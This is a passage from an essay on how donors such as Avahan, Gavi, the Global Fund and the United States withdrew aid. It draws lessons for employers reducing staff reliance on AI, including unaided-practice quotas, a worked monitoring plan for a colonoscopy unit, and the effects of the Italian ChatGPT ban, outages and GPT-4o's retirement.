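Avahan paid local charities and community groups to work with the people most at risk of HIV, mainly people who sold sex or injected drugs, transgender people, and men who have sex with men. Peer educators, most of them from these groups, gave out condoms and advice and referred people for tests. The foundation planned early to leave. It signed an outline agreement with the Indian government in 2006, and a second agreement in 2009 set the dates. By then the government had about 1,200 similar programmes of its own and enough money to take on more.

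*Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015) studied the handover as it happened. The government took over about 200 local programmes in three rounds. Mostly the same local organisations kept doing the work, but state AIDS agencies now paid and supervised them.

The first round, in 2009, went badly. Preparation began only one to three months ahead, and many peer educators heard about the change just before it happened or not at all. Government contracts often arrived months late, which left programmes short of cash and condoms. Nobody had decided whether the large charities that had supervised the programmes could keep helping, and one state agency told its charity to stop. *Management practices to support donor transition* (Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) quotes a state official who had expected few difficulties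 because the programmes were already running.

In the two years before the next round, the foundation and the charities appointed managers for the handover, gave it a budget, and agreed with the government what help the charities could give afterwards. They also built up reserves of condoms and medicines to cover gaps in government supply.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programmes handed over | 10% | 20% | 70% |
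| Start of preparation | 1–3 months before | About 6 months before | About 9 months before |
| Reserve supplies | Not planned | In two states | For every programme |
| Managers who said it went smoothly | No survey | 79% | 93% |

The later rounds may also have gone better because officials and charities had learned to trust each other, so it is hard to say how much the extra preparation helped. But starting with only a tenth of the programmes limited the harm from the foundation's mistakes and gave it time to correct them.

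### Did readiness predict later results?

Ozawa, Singh and colleagues (2016) interviewed the managers of 80 programmes and checked their records shortly before the 2011 and 2012 handovers. In *The Avahan Transition*, they turned the answers into a readiness score. A programme got 0 points if it had not told its staff about the handover, 1 if it had discussed it with them, and 2 if it had used their ideas in the plan. Other questions covered links with government clinics and the use of government rules on budgets and reports. The final score used 15 questions, for a maximum of 30 points. The average was 24 and the lowest was 16.

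Programmes with higher scores did better after the handover. For each extra point, the share of the target group that met a peer educator each month was about 2.5 percentage points higher, and peer educators gave out about two more condoms per person. Across all programmes with data, both measures held steady for at least six months. Peer educators reached about 74 per cent of the target group each month and gave out about 38 condoms per person.

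One of the 15 questions was how many people the programme was already reaching, so a strong programme could score well beforehand and do well later for the same reason. That overlap can't easily explain why programmes with higher scores also kept up their own earlier coverage better. But the coverage figures come from only 55 programmes, and six months is a short time.

The readiness score did not predict whether programmes kept Avahan's own ways of working, such as its steady flow of supplies. This is not very surprising, because preparing for the handover to government meant giving some of them up. For example, a programme scored well for buying medicines through government channels, but those channels were less reliable. About 30 per cent of programmes ran short of condoms or medicines within a few months. The measure of what programmes had kept may also have been poor. Bennett, Ozawa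 and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring and Evaluating Transition and Sustainability of Donor-Funded Programs*, were confident in the readiness measures but unsure about this one.

The readiness score is a limited model for AI because it mostly measured preparation. No programme had to run for three months on government money and supplies before the foundation left. A similar checklist for AI might cover whether staff had taken a course on working without it and knew whom to call during an outage. Both would be useful to know, but neither would show that staff could do the work without AI.

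### What communities lost

Rodríguez, Tripathi and colleagues (2015), in *From me to HIV*, interviewed peer educators and the people they served at 15 of the programmes. Before the handover, many programmes treated ordinary illnesses, including those of sex workers' children. They also held dances, festivals and baby showers for transgender members. Under the government, they concentrated on HIV tests, condoms and referrals to public clinics, and most of the events and free refreshments stopped. Many peer educators took a pay cut. Because the government also capped travel money, some had to pay part of their own fares.

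Many sex workers said that staff at government clinics now treated them with more respect, and that they liked going to the same clinics as everyone else. Transgender people had more mixed feelings, since they could not blend in there and feared that others would guess their HIV status. Some of the complaints about clinics had faded when the researchers returned one to three years later.

These interviews can't show how common each view was, but they describe losses that wouldn't appear in figures on coverage and condoms. Programme managers mostly thought the changes to community activities were improvements, while the people who had attended the activities missed them. An employer that reduces AI use should therefore ask the people it serves as well as its managers. For example, a clinic might keep its diagnoses just as accurate without AI by giving each patient less time, and a test of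 accuracy wouldn't show this.

### Groups that were already independent

Kenya's savings groups had a harder test than the Avahan programmes. Members of these groups pay in small sums, lend the money to one another and share the interest. Rogers and Coates found that most of the groups in the Kenyan food aid projects were running independently well before the projects ended, and that they lasted well afterwards. While project staff were still nearby to help, they could see whether a group kept its accounts and collected its loans.

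Early independence may not be the main reason these groups lasted. A savings group gets its money from its members, so it does not depend on outside supplies as Kenya's health volunteers did. Every member also wants the loans repaid, so the groups might have lasted even if the projects had left sooner. Still, having people work independently before the helper leaves takes little extra effort and reveals problems while someone can still fix them.

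### Making countries pay a rising share

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reduces its help by asking countries to pay more. Countries below the World Bank's low-income line, which was $1,085 per person in 2023, pay a set amount for each dose. Once a country's income passes that line, its payments start to rise. The country enters the last phase when its income has passed a second line, $1,730 in 2023, and it is paying at least 35 per cent of its vaccine costs. Eight years later it pays the full cost. If its share rose evenly from 35 per cent, the increase would be about 8 percentage points a year. Until 2023 the last phase took five years, which would have meant 13 points a year.

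A rising share gives a finance ministry some practice at paying, but a country can pay its share and still be unready. In an internal audit of the process, Gavi (2024) found that Nigeria was using World Bank loans to meet its payments, so the payments did not show that it could find the money in its own budget. The auditors also found that outside partners often kept managing vaccination programmes throughout the last phase. Technical assistance changed little when a country entered that phase, and some of it drew skilled people away from the national programme. None of the five last-phase countries the auditors reviewed had properly checked whether its arrangements for overseeing vaccination would work after Gavi left. At least two countries had long vaccine shortages after Gavi's support ended.

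Gavi has had to change several countries' exit dates. Nigeria was due to leave in 2021 and now has until 2028. Papua New Guinea's date moved from 2020 to 2025 and then to 2027. Congo-Brazzaville left, became eligible again in 2019, and returned to the last phase of support in 2024. These extensions probably protected children from a badly timed exit, but a government that expects another extension has less reason to prepare.

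The auditors also warned that national figures can hide weak regions. In Kenya, about 89 per cent of children get all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But *Are we ready to transition from the Global Alliance for Vaccines* reports a gap of almost 73 percentage points between the best county, Nakuru, and the worst, Garissa, so the national figure could make Kenya look ready to take over well before Garissa was.

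### What happened after countries left Gavi

Vaccination rates rise and fall for many reasons, so a fall after exit does not show that the exit caused it. To address this, Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten (2023), in *Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance*, built a synthetic control for each country that had left. Each control was a weighted average of countries still getting help from Gavi, with the weights chosen to match the past of the country that had left.

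Suppose a country vaccinated 80 per cent of its children before it left. In the same period, country X vaccinated 90 per cent and country Y 65 per cent, so a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on X and 0.4 on Y, also comes to 80. If X later reaches 92 and Y reaches 70, the same weights predict about 83 for the country that left. If it reaches only 79, it is about 4 points below the prediction.

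The study covered eight countries up to 2020. China and Guyana did better than predicted on vaccination. Albania, Bhutan and Georgia did about as well as predicted overall, although coverage fell in places. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine did worse. By 2020, 68 per cent of Bosnian children had the measles vaccine, about 25 percentage points below the prediction. Ukraine's rate fell steeply and then recovered, but was still about 12 points below the prediction. Turkmenistan is hard to classify because its measles coverage was better than predicted, its record on child deaths was worse, and the paper is inconsistent about its coverage with the three-dose vaccine.

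Gavi's exit may have had little to do with the two clear failures. Vaccination rates in both countries were unstable or falling before Gavi left. In Ukraine, a political crisis and rumours about unsafe vaccines frightened parents at about the same time. Kolesar and colleagues suggest that Gavi should have treated the earlier instability as a warning and considered delaying its exit. Their study left out countries such as Honduras that kept receiving substantial sums after their final grant. Excluding these countries, which needed extra help, may make exits look more successful than they were.

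*Countries on the Edge* (Kim, 2025) later found less encouraging results when it compared 19 countries that had left Gavi with 26 low- and middle-income countries that Gavi had never supported. By 2023, after the COVID-19 pandemic, measles vaccination coverage had fallen 5.7 percentage points further in the countries that had left. The two groups may have differed in other ways that mattered during a pandemic, so this does not prove that the countries left too early. But countries that seemed to manage well in ordinary years may have lacked the spare capacity to cope with a crisis.

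### A procedure for reducing help

These cases suggest a procedure for withdrawing help. The helper first sets a test of what people must be able to do, and how well. People must then pass it while working without help for long enough to meet ordinary problems. The helper then reduces support in steps, starting where a failure would do least harm and keeping some help in reserve. A year or more later, the helper tests people again, if possible alongside a similar group that kept its support.

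Neither Avahan nor Gavi followed the whole procedure. Avahan handed over in stages and kept reserves, but tested preparation instead of independent work. Gavi reduced its funding in steps, but judged countries partly by their income. No study has tested the complete procedure, even in foreign aid, so the case for it rests on what went wrong when donors left parts out.

An employer can also withhold AI from new staff until they have passed the test, rather than taking it away from people who already rely on it. This is easier to arrange, since nobody has to give up a tool they like, and it protects people who might otherwise never learn the skill.

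### Practice before and after getting AI

*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals might restrict junior doctors' access to AI until they have basic clinical skills, and then monitor those skills over time. Singh and colleagues list a related rule, staged access, in which people get more AI help as they progress. For instance, a trainee radiologist might read scans alone at first. After passing a test, they could see the AI's reading once they had written down their own. After passing a second test, they could use AI from the start on most scans.

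Some employers ask for a minimum number of unaided cases instead of a test. A number is easy to check, but a slow learner may still make dangerous mistakes after 200 cases, while a quick one may be ready after 80. A test with a pass mark avoids this problem if there are enough cases to measure someone fairly. An employer could combine the two methods by asking for 100 unaided cases before anyone takes the test.

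If people learn from AI, as the Kraków trainees may have done, holding it back delays that learning. An employer should therefore keep the first stage short and check whether people who get AI earlier end up better or worse.

People who already use AI need regular practice without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes an "AI-Off" test for trainee surgeons in some case conferences, examinations and planning exercises. The trainee assesses the case alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and then has to explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. A good reason for disagreeing can count for more than agreement. The test poses no risk to patients if it uses old cases.

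Some professionals have started practicing on their own initiative. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiation oncology staff who use an AI system to plan cancer treatment. Several felt they had become slower at planning without it. One doctor now makes at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predict the AI's plan and the closest guess wins a coffee. But the people who most need such practice may be the least likely to choose it, and predicting the AI's plan takes far less skill than making one. These habits would help more if employers gave everyone time to make a full plan without the AI and had a colleague check it.

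### How pilots keep in practice

Aviation has firmer rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Pilots who fall short must requalify, often in a simulator, before they fly passengers again. In 2013 the FAA also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable, because it had seen errors in manual flying increase.

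A pilot can meet the 90-day rule while the autopilot flies most of every trip. Hand-flying practice may also miss the skills that fade most, if Casner and colleagues are right that automation harms pilots' ability to follow a situation and diagnose failures more than it harms their hand-flying. Simulator training can cover those skills better. Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, which requires them to work out which instruments to trust.

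Hospitals and offices can combine a quota, a time limit and a consequence in the same way, but they would find it harder to find an equivalent of the simulator. Pilots can rehearse a rare emergency in one without risk to anyone, while a doctor who practises without AI on patients may miss something it would have found. In many jobs the closest substitute is working through recorded cases, though these don't let people practise handling an instrument or talking with a client.

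### Bans in schools

The two largest American school districts took a different course in September 2026. According to Education Week, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

A ban protects pupils' practice, at least in the classroom. The Turkish experiment gives some support for one, since pupils with an open chatbot learned less. A ban is also easier for teachers to enforce than a rule based on what each pupil can do. But a ban alone doesn't establish when a pupil is ready for AI. New York's rule is based on stage of schooling, much as Gavi's is based on national income, so it allows AI for a 15-year-old who can't add fractions but not for a 12-year-old who can.

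A staged rule would go topic by topic. Pupils might work on linear equations without AI until they passed a short test, then use AI on harder problems that contain such equations. The following term they would take another test without AI, and those who failed would go back to practising without it. This would take more of teachers' time, and pupils could still use a chatbot at home under either rule. Los Angeles could use its moratorium to write and try out these tests, and to measure what pupils can do now, while fewer of them use AI in class.

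### A plan for a colonoscopy unit

The following plan is for a hypothetical unit whose ten doctors do 4,100 colonoscopies a year. The unit is about to introduce AI and wants to know whether doctors who use it get worse at finding adenomas without it.

It first has to decide how many examinations it needs. The fall reported in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, makes a reasonable target. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in either direction, the unit needs this many examinations in each period:

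7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after, and 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. With rates of 0.284 and 0.224, the formula gives about 820, more than the Polish study had in either period.

The unit therefore records the results of 820 examinations before it switches the AI on. Suppose the rate is 28.4 per cent. Once the AI is on, doctors do one examination in five without it, which gives another 820 unaided examinations a year, or about seven a month for each doctor. A computer picks these at random beforehand so that doctors can't save the easy patients for them. The unit also records patients' ages and the withdrawal time, which critics said were missing from the Polish study.

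The unit then sets a floor of 25 per cent for unaided detection and decides to act if the rate drops below it. The table shows how often the measured rate would fall below the floor by chance when nothing had changed, and how often the rule would catch a true fall to 22.4 per cent.

| | Unaided examinations | False alarm if the true rate is still 28.4% | Alarm if the true rate is 22.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
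| One doctor, one year | 82 | 25% | 72% |
| Whole unit, three months | 205 | 15% | 83% |
| Whole unit, one year | 820 | 1% | 96% |

A year of results from the whole unit gives a fairly reliable answer, but one doctor's results do not. Even if all ten doctors were as good as ever, two or three would fall below the floor in a typical year. A single doctor would need ten years to collect 820 unaided examinations. The unit should therefore treat a low individual figure as a reason for a colleague to watch a few examinations, not as proof of lost skill.

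The unit's average can also hide a real problem, much as Kenya's figure hides Garissa. If one doctor's true rate fell to 15 per cent and the others stayed the same, the unit's rate would drop only to about 27 per cent. Watching every doctor at work once or twice a year would help catch this. So would a quicker measure, such as the polyp detection rate that Pedersen and colleagues used, which doesn't require waiting for laboratory results but is only a stand-in for adenoma detection.

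If the rate falls below the floor, the unit first checks whether its patients were younger or its doctors were hurrying. If neither explains the fall, the doctors need more practice. It would be safer to train them on recorded examinations and keep the quota at one in five than to double the unaided examinations, which would send more patients to doctors who are missing growths. A second doctor would also watch the unaided examinations, but would have to stay silent about any findings until the first had finished looking, so that the results still showed what the first doctor could find alone. After six months, the unit would have 410 new results to compare with the floor.

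Even when all goes well, the quota may harm some patients. If AI raises detection by 5 percentage points, doctors doing 820 examinations a year without it would miss adenomas in about 41 more patients. They could make up part of the loss by looking for longer. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* cites evidence that each extra minute, up to 13 minutes, can raise adenoma detection by 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the existing rate, one more minute would find adenomas in about 14 of those 41 patients and take the unit less than 14 hours a year. The unit would have to allow the same extra minute when it measured its starting rate. Otherwise, the longer look could hide a loss of skill.

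The unit could prevent more of the harm by running the software in the background. The software would show its marks only after the doctor had inspected a section of the bowel, and the unit would count only the adenomas that the doctor found before seeing the marks. Doctors might look less carefully if they knew the marks were coming, so the unit would still need some examinations without AI.

Most colonoscopies can wait a day or two for an AI system to restart, so the quota is worthwhile mainly if the unit expects longer interruptions or expects growths that only a practised doctor would see. A unit that thought both were rare could reasonably set the quota at one examination in ten and wait two years for each full result.

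The unit should compare each year's rate with the one it recorded before it had AI. If detection fell by 1.5 percentage points a year, the drop from one year to the next would not look alarming, but after four years the rate would be down to 22.4 per cent. Doctors will also leave during that time, and some of their replacements will have trained with AI from the start. The unit needs a separate record of what each new doctor can do without AI on arrival to tell whether a lower rate came from lost skill or from a change of staff.

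## When help stops without a plan

A hospital that tests its doctors before it cuts back on AI can slow down if the results are poor, but a sudden stop leaves no time to adjust. The Gates Foundation spent years preparing India to take over Avahan. But the Global Fund, an international body that pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, ended its HIV support to Romania in June 2010 with no transition plan, according to IDPC's *The impact of transition from Global Fund Support to governmental funding* (2016).

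### Romania's needle exchanges

Charities ran Romania's needle exchanges, which give clean syringes to people who inject drugs so that they don't spread HIV by sharing used ones. UNICEF and the Open Society Institute stopped funding the exchanges at about the same time. Soon afterwards, Time's *Eve of an HIV Epidemic in Romania* put the HIV rate among people who inject drugs at 1 per cent, the lowest in Eastern Europe, but warned that the loss of funding could reverse this success.

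The number of charities giving out syringes fell from six in 2009 to two in 2012, according to *Roundtable on the HIV situation among people who inject drugs in Romania*, a report by the European Union's agencies for disease control (ECDC) and drugs (EMCDDA). The table combines its 2012 figures with earlier ones from *HIV/AIDS among injecting drug users in Romania*, by Botescu, Abagiu and colleagues. The drug use surveys cover Bucharest, where most of the new cases were.

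| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syringes given out | 1.7 million | 984,000 | 895,000 | 1 million |
| New HIV cases among people who inject drugs | 7 | 14 | 129 | 255 |
| Mainly inject heroin | 97% | 67% | no survey | 38% |
| Mainly inject stimulants | 3% at most | 31% | no survey | 49% |

More testing can't explain the jump in 2011, because public clinics tested 626 people who inject drugs in 2007 and only 49 in 2011. Health workers became more alert to the risk in 2012, so better detection may account for some of that year's increase. It is also unclear how many people who inject drugs had HIV by then. A survey in Bucharest found it in 53 per cent, but the figure was 25 per cent among those starting addiction treatment.

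The Romanian government had set aside money for services like these from 2009 to 2012, but Botescu and colleagues report that it had no legal way to award grants to the charities that would run them. Romania also had four health ministers in two years, and its anti-drug agency had closed and reopened only in April 2011.

### Fewer needles or new drugs?

The new stimulants were legal until 2011, and shops sold them as "legal highs". People injected them 6 to 10 times a day, compared with 3 to 5 times for heroin, so they needed more syringes just as the supply shrank. The drugs spread in the same year the Global Fund left, so their effects are hard to separate. Botescu and colleagues list both as possible causes of the outbreak but don't estimate how much each contributed.

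A rough calculation suggests that the loss of syringes and the switch to stimulants both mattered. Suppose heroin users inject four times a day and stimulant users eight times. In 2009, when nearly everyone used heroin, charities gave out 95 syringes a year for each person who injected, enough for 6.5 per cent of injections. In 2012, when about half used stimulants, they gave out 52, enough for 2.4 per cent. The loss of syringes alone would have cut that share to 3.6 per cent, and the switch to stimulants alone to 4.3 per cent. Even 6.5 per cent is very low, so most people must have reused syringes or bought their own. The calculation leaves out the HIV tests and advice that the charities had also offered.

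Outbreaks elsewhere show that stimulant injecting can spread HIV even where no donor has left. *Is your syringe services program cost-saving to society?* lists outbreaks in Dublin, Tel Aviv, Luxembourg and Glasgow that followed a rise in stimulant injecting. Each caused about 30 to 65 extra cases, compared with roughly 300 in Bucharest. Athens had more than 500, which the paper attributes to recession, homelessness and weak HIV prevention. The cities differ in size and many other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that new drugs started Bucharest's outbreak and the loss of services made it much larger.

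The European Union and other donors later paid to reopen some of the needle exchanges. People who inject drugs made up 32.2 per cent of new HIV diagnoses in 2013 and 11 per cent in 2019, according to *HIV, HCV and HIV-HCV Coinfections in the General Population versus Inmates*. But Romania had replaced one outside funder with others. At the end of 2020 its main provider, the charity ARAS, closed its mobile service for lack of money. Sárosi (2021) reports in *Romania* that the state still had no system for funding such work.

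### What Serbia kept

Serbia's last Global Fund grant for HIV ended in September 2014, a few months after floods had damaged its economy. *Lost in Transition* (Stuykite, 2017) reports that in 2015 Serbian sources replaced only 6 per cent of the grant money that charities had been receiving each year. No charity in Belgrade still ran services for people who inject drugs, sex workers or men who have sex with men. A drop-in centre in Novi Sad needed €30,000 and got €2,000 from the city, so volunteers kept it open and brought in needles from neighbouring countries.

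The government did keep opioid substitution treatment, in which clinics give people a medicine such as methadone so that they inject less. It took over the cost and expanded the treatment from about 2,600 people in 2013 to more than 4,000 in 2015. The 2015 figure was about a fifth of the estimated number of people who inject drugs, while Romania reached less than a tenth in 2013. The state could pay for the treatment through its health insurance fund because public clinics already provided it, but it had no comparable way to pay charities.

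HIV did not surge among people who inject drugs in Serbia. The rate was about 3 per cent in 2013 and 2.3 per cent in 2021, according to Burnet Institute's *Allocation of HIV Resources towards Maximizing the Impact of Funding* (2023). The 2021 sample was small, and the proportion who said they used shared needles rose from about 16 per cent to more than 30 per cent, though a change in the survey may explain this. Serbia shows that a badly planned exit need not cause an outbreak, but the needle exchanges were not necessarily dispensable, because the wider treatment programme may have made up for their loss.

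HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men had already passed 5 per cent when the grant ended, so the exit can't have started the rise. But it did close services just as more people needed them. The increase made Serbia eligible for Global Fund money again, and from 2019 the country received more than $0.3 million a year for prevention.

Counts of people served can hide this kind of damage. After the Global Fund left Mexico, a needle exchange in Tijuana recorded 2,140 contacts with clients, up from 932, according to *Evaluating the impact of global fund withdrawal on needle and syringe provision*. But it gave out five syringes per contact instead of 60 and worked in three places instead of 14. An employer that loses its AI could make the same mistake by counting the customers its staff answer rather than the problems they solve.

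### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025, and within days officials told aid organisations to stop work. Theopista Masenge, a children's doctor, was introducing new treatments for children with high levels of HIV at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when she got a call telling her to stop at once, Kent (2026) reports in *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*. The administration soon allowed some life-saving work to resume. But over the year it ended 80 per cent of global health awards, according to *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026), an analysis by the American campaign group Public Citizen. USAID stopped running programmes on 1 July 2025, and the State Department took over what was left.

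That September the administration published its America First Global Health Strategy, which replaces most of the old grants with five-year agreements between governments. By September 2026, 35 countries had signed one, according to *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026). Kenya was the first. The United States promised it up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. The agreements would tie some American money to milestones and performance targets, according to the Center for Global Development's *Five Lessons for Pay-for-Results in the State Department's Global Health MOUs* (2026).

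The agreements are a form of co-financing, and the recipient's share rises quickly. In 18 countries, American health funding will be 59 per cent below its pre-2025 level by 2030, according to Public Citizen's figures in Cullinan (2026), *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%*. A country that used to get $100 million a year would have to replace $59 million of it or do without some of the services. Gavi, by comparison, allows eight years for the last phase of its exit.

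### Measured losses and projected deaths

The foundation amfAR, which funds AIDS research, surveyed organisations that had received money from PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme. Ungar (2026), in *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV*, reports that 166 groups in 46 countries replied, nearly a quarter of those amfAR contacted. They had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and lost more than 16,000 full-time staff because their awards were terminated. Most reported disruption to HIV treatment, testing and the prevention of infection in babies, although the US government had told them to continue all three. Most groups that had served sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people or people who inject drugs had permanently ended at least one service for them.

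These totals cover only the groups that replied. Groups that had shut down completely may have been less likely to reply, which would make the survey understate the damage. Some groups still receiving American money may also not have replied, which would make the typical group look worse off than it was. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Duke University also found severe and sustained declines in HIV services for vulnerable groups in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

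*Sustaining HIV/AIDS treatment efforts in wake of cuts* (Roeder, March 2026) reported that fewer patients had so far dropped out of HIV treatment than researchers had predicted. Deaths could still rise, because a person who catches HIV after a prevention service closes may not fall ill for years.

The largest figures for deaths come from models. EATG's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide from infectious diseases* reports a projection of 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with an uncertainty range of about 8 million to 20 million. The projection uses estimates of how much death rates had fallen where USAID spent more to calculate what would happen if most of the spending stopped. The result depends on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace. A widely quoted online counter by Brooke Nichols of Boston University had passed 600,000 deaths by late 2025.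 It is also a model, and multiplies lost funding by estimates of the deaths such funding prevents.

The projections are useful for deciding how urgent the problem is, but they can't show how well countries have coped, because they largely assume how countries would respond. Measuring how they coped would take death records or household surveys that researchers could compare with earlier trends. The cuts have made this harder, since the United States paid for many of the surveys that poor countries use to estimate child deaths.

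### The case for the cuts

Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the strategy as a remedy for "inefficient and wasteful" programmes that had made countries dependent. According to the strategy, only about 40 per cent of American health aid paid for supplies and frontline health workers, and the rest went on technical assistance, management and overheads. It also criticises the separate clinics, supply chains and data systems that donors built alongside governments' own.

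Much of this agrees with the record of capacity building, in which foreign experts often did a ministry's work without making the ministry more capable. But the 40 per cent figure doesn't show that the rest was wasted, since someone has to train nurses, check laboratory results and get drugs to clinics. The evidence also gives little support for stopping aid without notice, as the doctor in Mbeya could not hand over a programme during a phone call.

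In *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements* (2026), Charles Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, agrees that countries should pay for and run their own health services as far as they can, but argues that the agreements overestimate how far that is possible, especially in the short term and in the poorest countries. Governments signed under financial pressure, he writes, and in many cases both sides knew, or should have known, that they could not keep their promises. As a backstop for life-saving services, Kenny wants the administration to use money Congress has already approved.

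*Assessing Co-Financing Requirements in the America First Global Health Strategy MOU Countries* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, supports the concern about cost. Many of these countries already had to pay a share towards Global Fund programmes, and KFF finds that the American requirement adds significantly to that burden. A finance ministry that could make either payment alone might be unable to make both.

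Namibia faces a different kind of exit. The United States plans to phase out its HIV support there after Namibia, like Ghana and Zimbabwe, refused the American terms, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data. Namibia is better placed than most countries because its government was already paying for more than half of its HIV programme, and a phase-out gives it some time to prepare. Romania also had three years to prepare, because a 2007 rule excluded members of the European Union, which it had just joined, from Global Fund money for HIV. Its government did not use that time to set up a way to pay charities.

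### How African governments responded

Early estimates suggest that aid from individual donor countries to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 26 per cent in 2025. In *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?*, Aoyagi (2026) uses International Monetary Fund surveys of 28 African countries to describe how governments reacted. Some let aid-funded programmes lapse. Many moved money from elsewhere in the budget, often from roads and other public investment. Others borrowed more, and some tried to collect more tax.

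Letting a clinic close protects the budget but harms its patients. Cutting investment is easier politically because nobody loses an existing service, but it slows later growth. Borrowing adds to debts that are already high in many countries, and better tax collection takes years. Governments also had less help than in earlier downturns, because the international bodies and charities that used to fill gaps were short of money themselves. Aoyagi adds that replacing the organisations that delivered the aid will take time, which a ministry can't do with money alone.

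An employer that loses an AI system would face similar choices, though this is only an analogy. It could leave the work undone, take people off other tasks, pay for expensive temporary help or train its own staff. Training is the slowest option, as collecting more tax is for a government that loses aid, so it has to start before the AI stops.

### Italy without ChatGPT

The best-known sudden loss of access to an AI tool happened in Italy. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over privacy, and the company blocked ChatGPT for Italian users until 28 April.

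The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose sharply, as did use of Tor, one such tool. Many people therefore seem to have recovered by getting the AI back, so the recovery doesn't show how well they worked without it.

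Their later paper, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Beginners may have improved because they stopped spending time on poor suggestions from the ChatGPT of early 2023, which made far more mistakes than current models. The difference between the two papers' results is a good reason not to rely on the figure of one half.

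The ban is also a weak guide to what would happen now. ChatGPT was four months old, so hardly anyone had used it long enough to lose a skill. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI tool, which the order didn't cover. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a month without it would probably disrupt them much more.

### Outages

Shorter failures are common. In June 2025 a fault disrupted ChatGPT for most of a working day. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied earlier outages and found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies that had just released news. Investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and some delayed or abandoned trades when it was unavailable. The study measured how much people traded, so it doesn't show whether they made worse decisions.

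By contrast, customer service agents kept some of their advantage during outages, perhaps because they could reuse earlier replies. Investors can't use an earlier summary to understand a new company report.

A short AI outage can affect an office for much longer than it lasts. Suppose an insurer receives 200 claims a day, and its staff can handle 220 with AI and 120 without it. A three-day outage leaves 240 claims waiting. When the AI returns, the staff can clear only 20 extra claims a day, so they need 12 working days to catch up. If they could handle 160 claims a day without AI, they would catch up in six.

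### The removal of GPT-4o

A provider can also withdraw a model while the rest of its service keeps running. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, and within about a day OpenAI said that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on for their work. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers kept access throughout.

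OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found two main kinds of complaint. Some people had built the model into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than most, so the posts can't show how common either complaint was among users.

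No published study seems to have measured how much these users' output fell. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so many users may have lost little besides the time they spent rewriting instructions that had suited the old model. But switching to a model that is better on average can still cause problems in a particular job. For example, a translator might have learned which mistakes GPT-4o tended to make, and would have to learn to spot new ones.

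### Notice, reserves and backstops

Advance notice that aid will end helps only if someone has a task to do before the aid stops. Macedonia and Montenegro lost their eligibility for Global Fund money in 2014. Montenegro's grant ended in June 2015, after one of the shortest transitions in the region, and its charities' services nearly collapsed. Macedonia had until 2017, and charities there used the time to campaign for a place in the national budget. By October 2017 the health ministry had signed contracts with 13 of them. Services still suffered for several months because the ministry had no working system for paying the charities.

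Reserve supplies can cover a delay in funding. Montenegro spent the last of its grant on a year's stock of needles, condoms and similar items, but this didn't cover wages for the people who gave them out. Avahan's reserves worked better because its organisations also had new contracts, though these came late. A reserve should therefore cover both wages and supplies for as long as replacement funding usually takes to arrive.

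Continuing a program can cost little compared with the harm of ending it. In Tijuana, distributing a syringe cost about $0.75, including the cost of running the service. At that price, Romania could have kept its needle exchanges at their 2009 level for about $1.2 million a year. HIV treatment in Romania costs about €6,000 per patient per year, according to *The impact of the Global Fund’s Eligibility Policy*, so treating the 255 people diagnosed in 2012 would cost about €1.5 million a year. Clean needles would not have prevented all of those infections, and prices in Bucharest and Tijuana may differ. But preventing even half of them would have saved enough on treatment within about two years to cover a year of needle exchange.

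A backstop can also weaken a government's reason to prepare. When Montenegro became eligible for Global Fund money again, Stuykite warned that the government might put off finding money of its own. The Global Fund therefore required the new money to pass through a system that the government would use to pay charities itself. Stuykite's report makes a strong case for this kind of bridge funding, but the Open Society Foundations published the report and were paying for some of that funding, so they were partly judging their own work.

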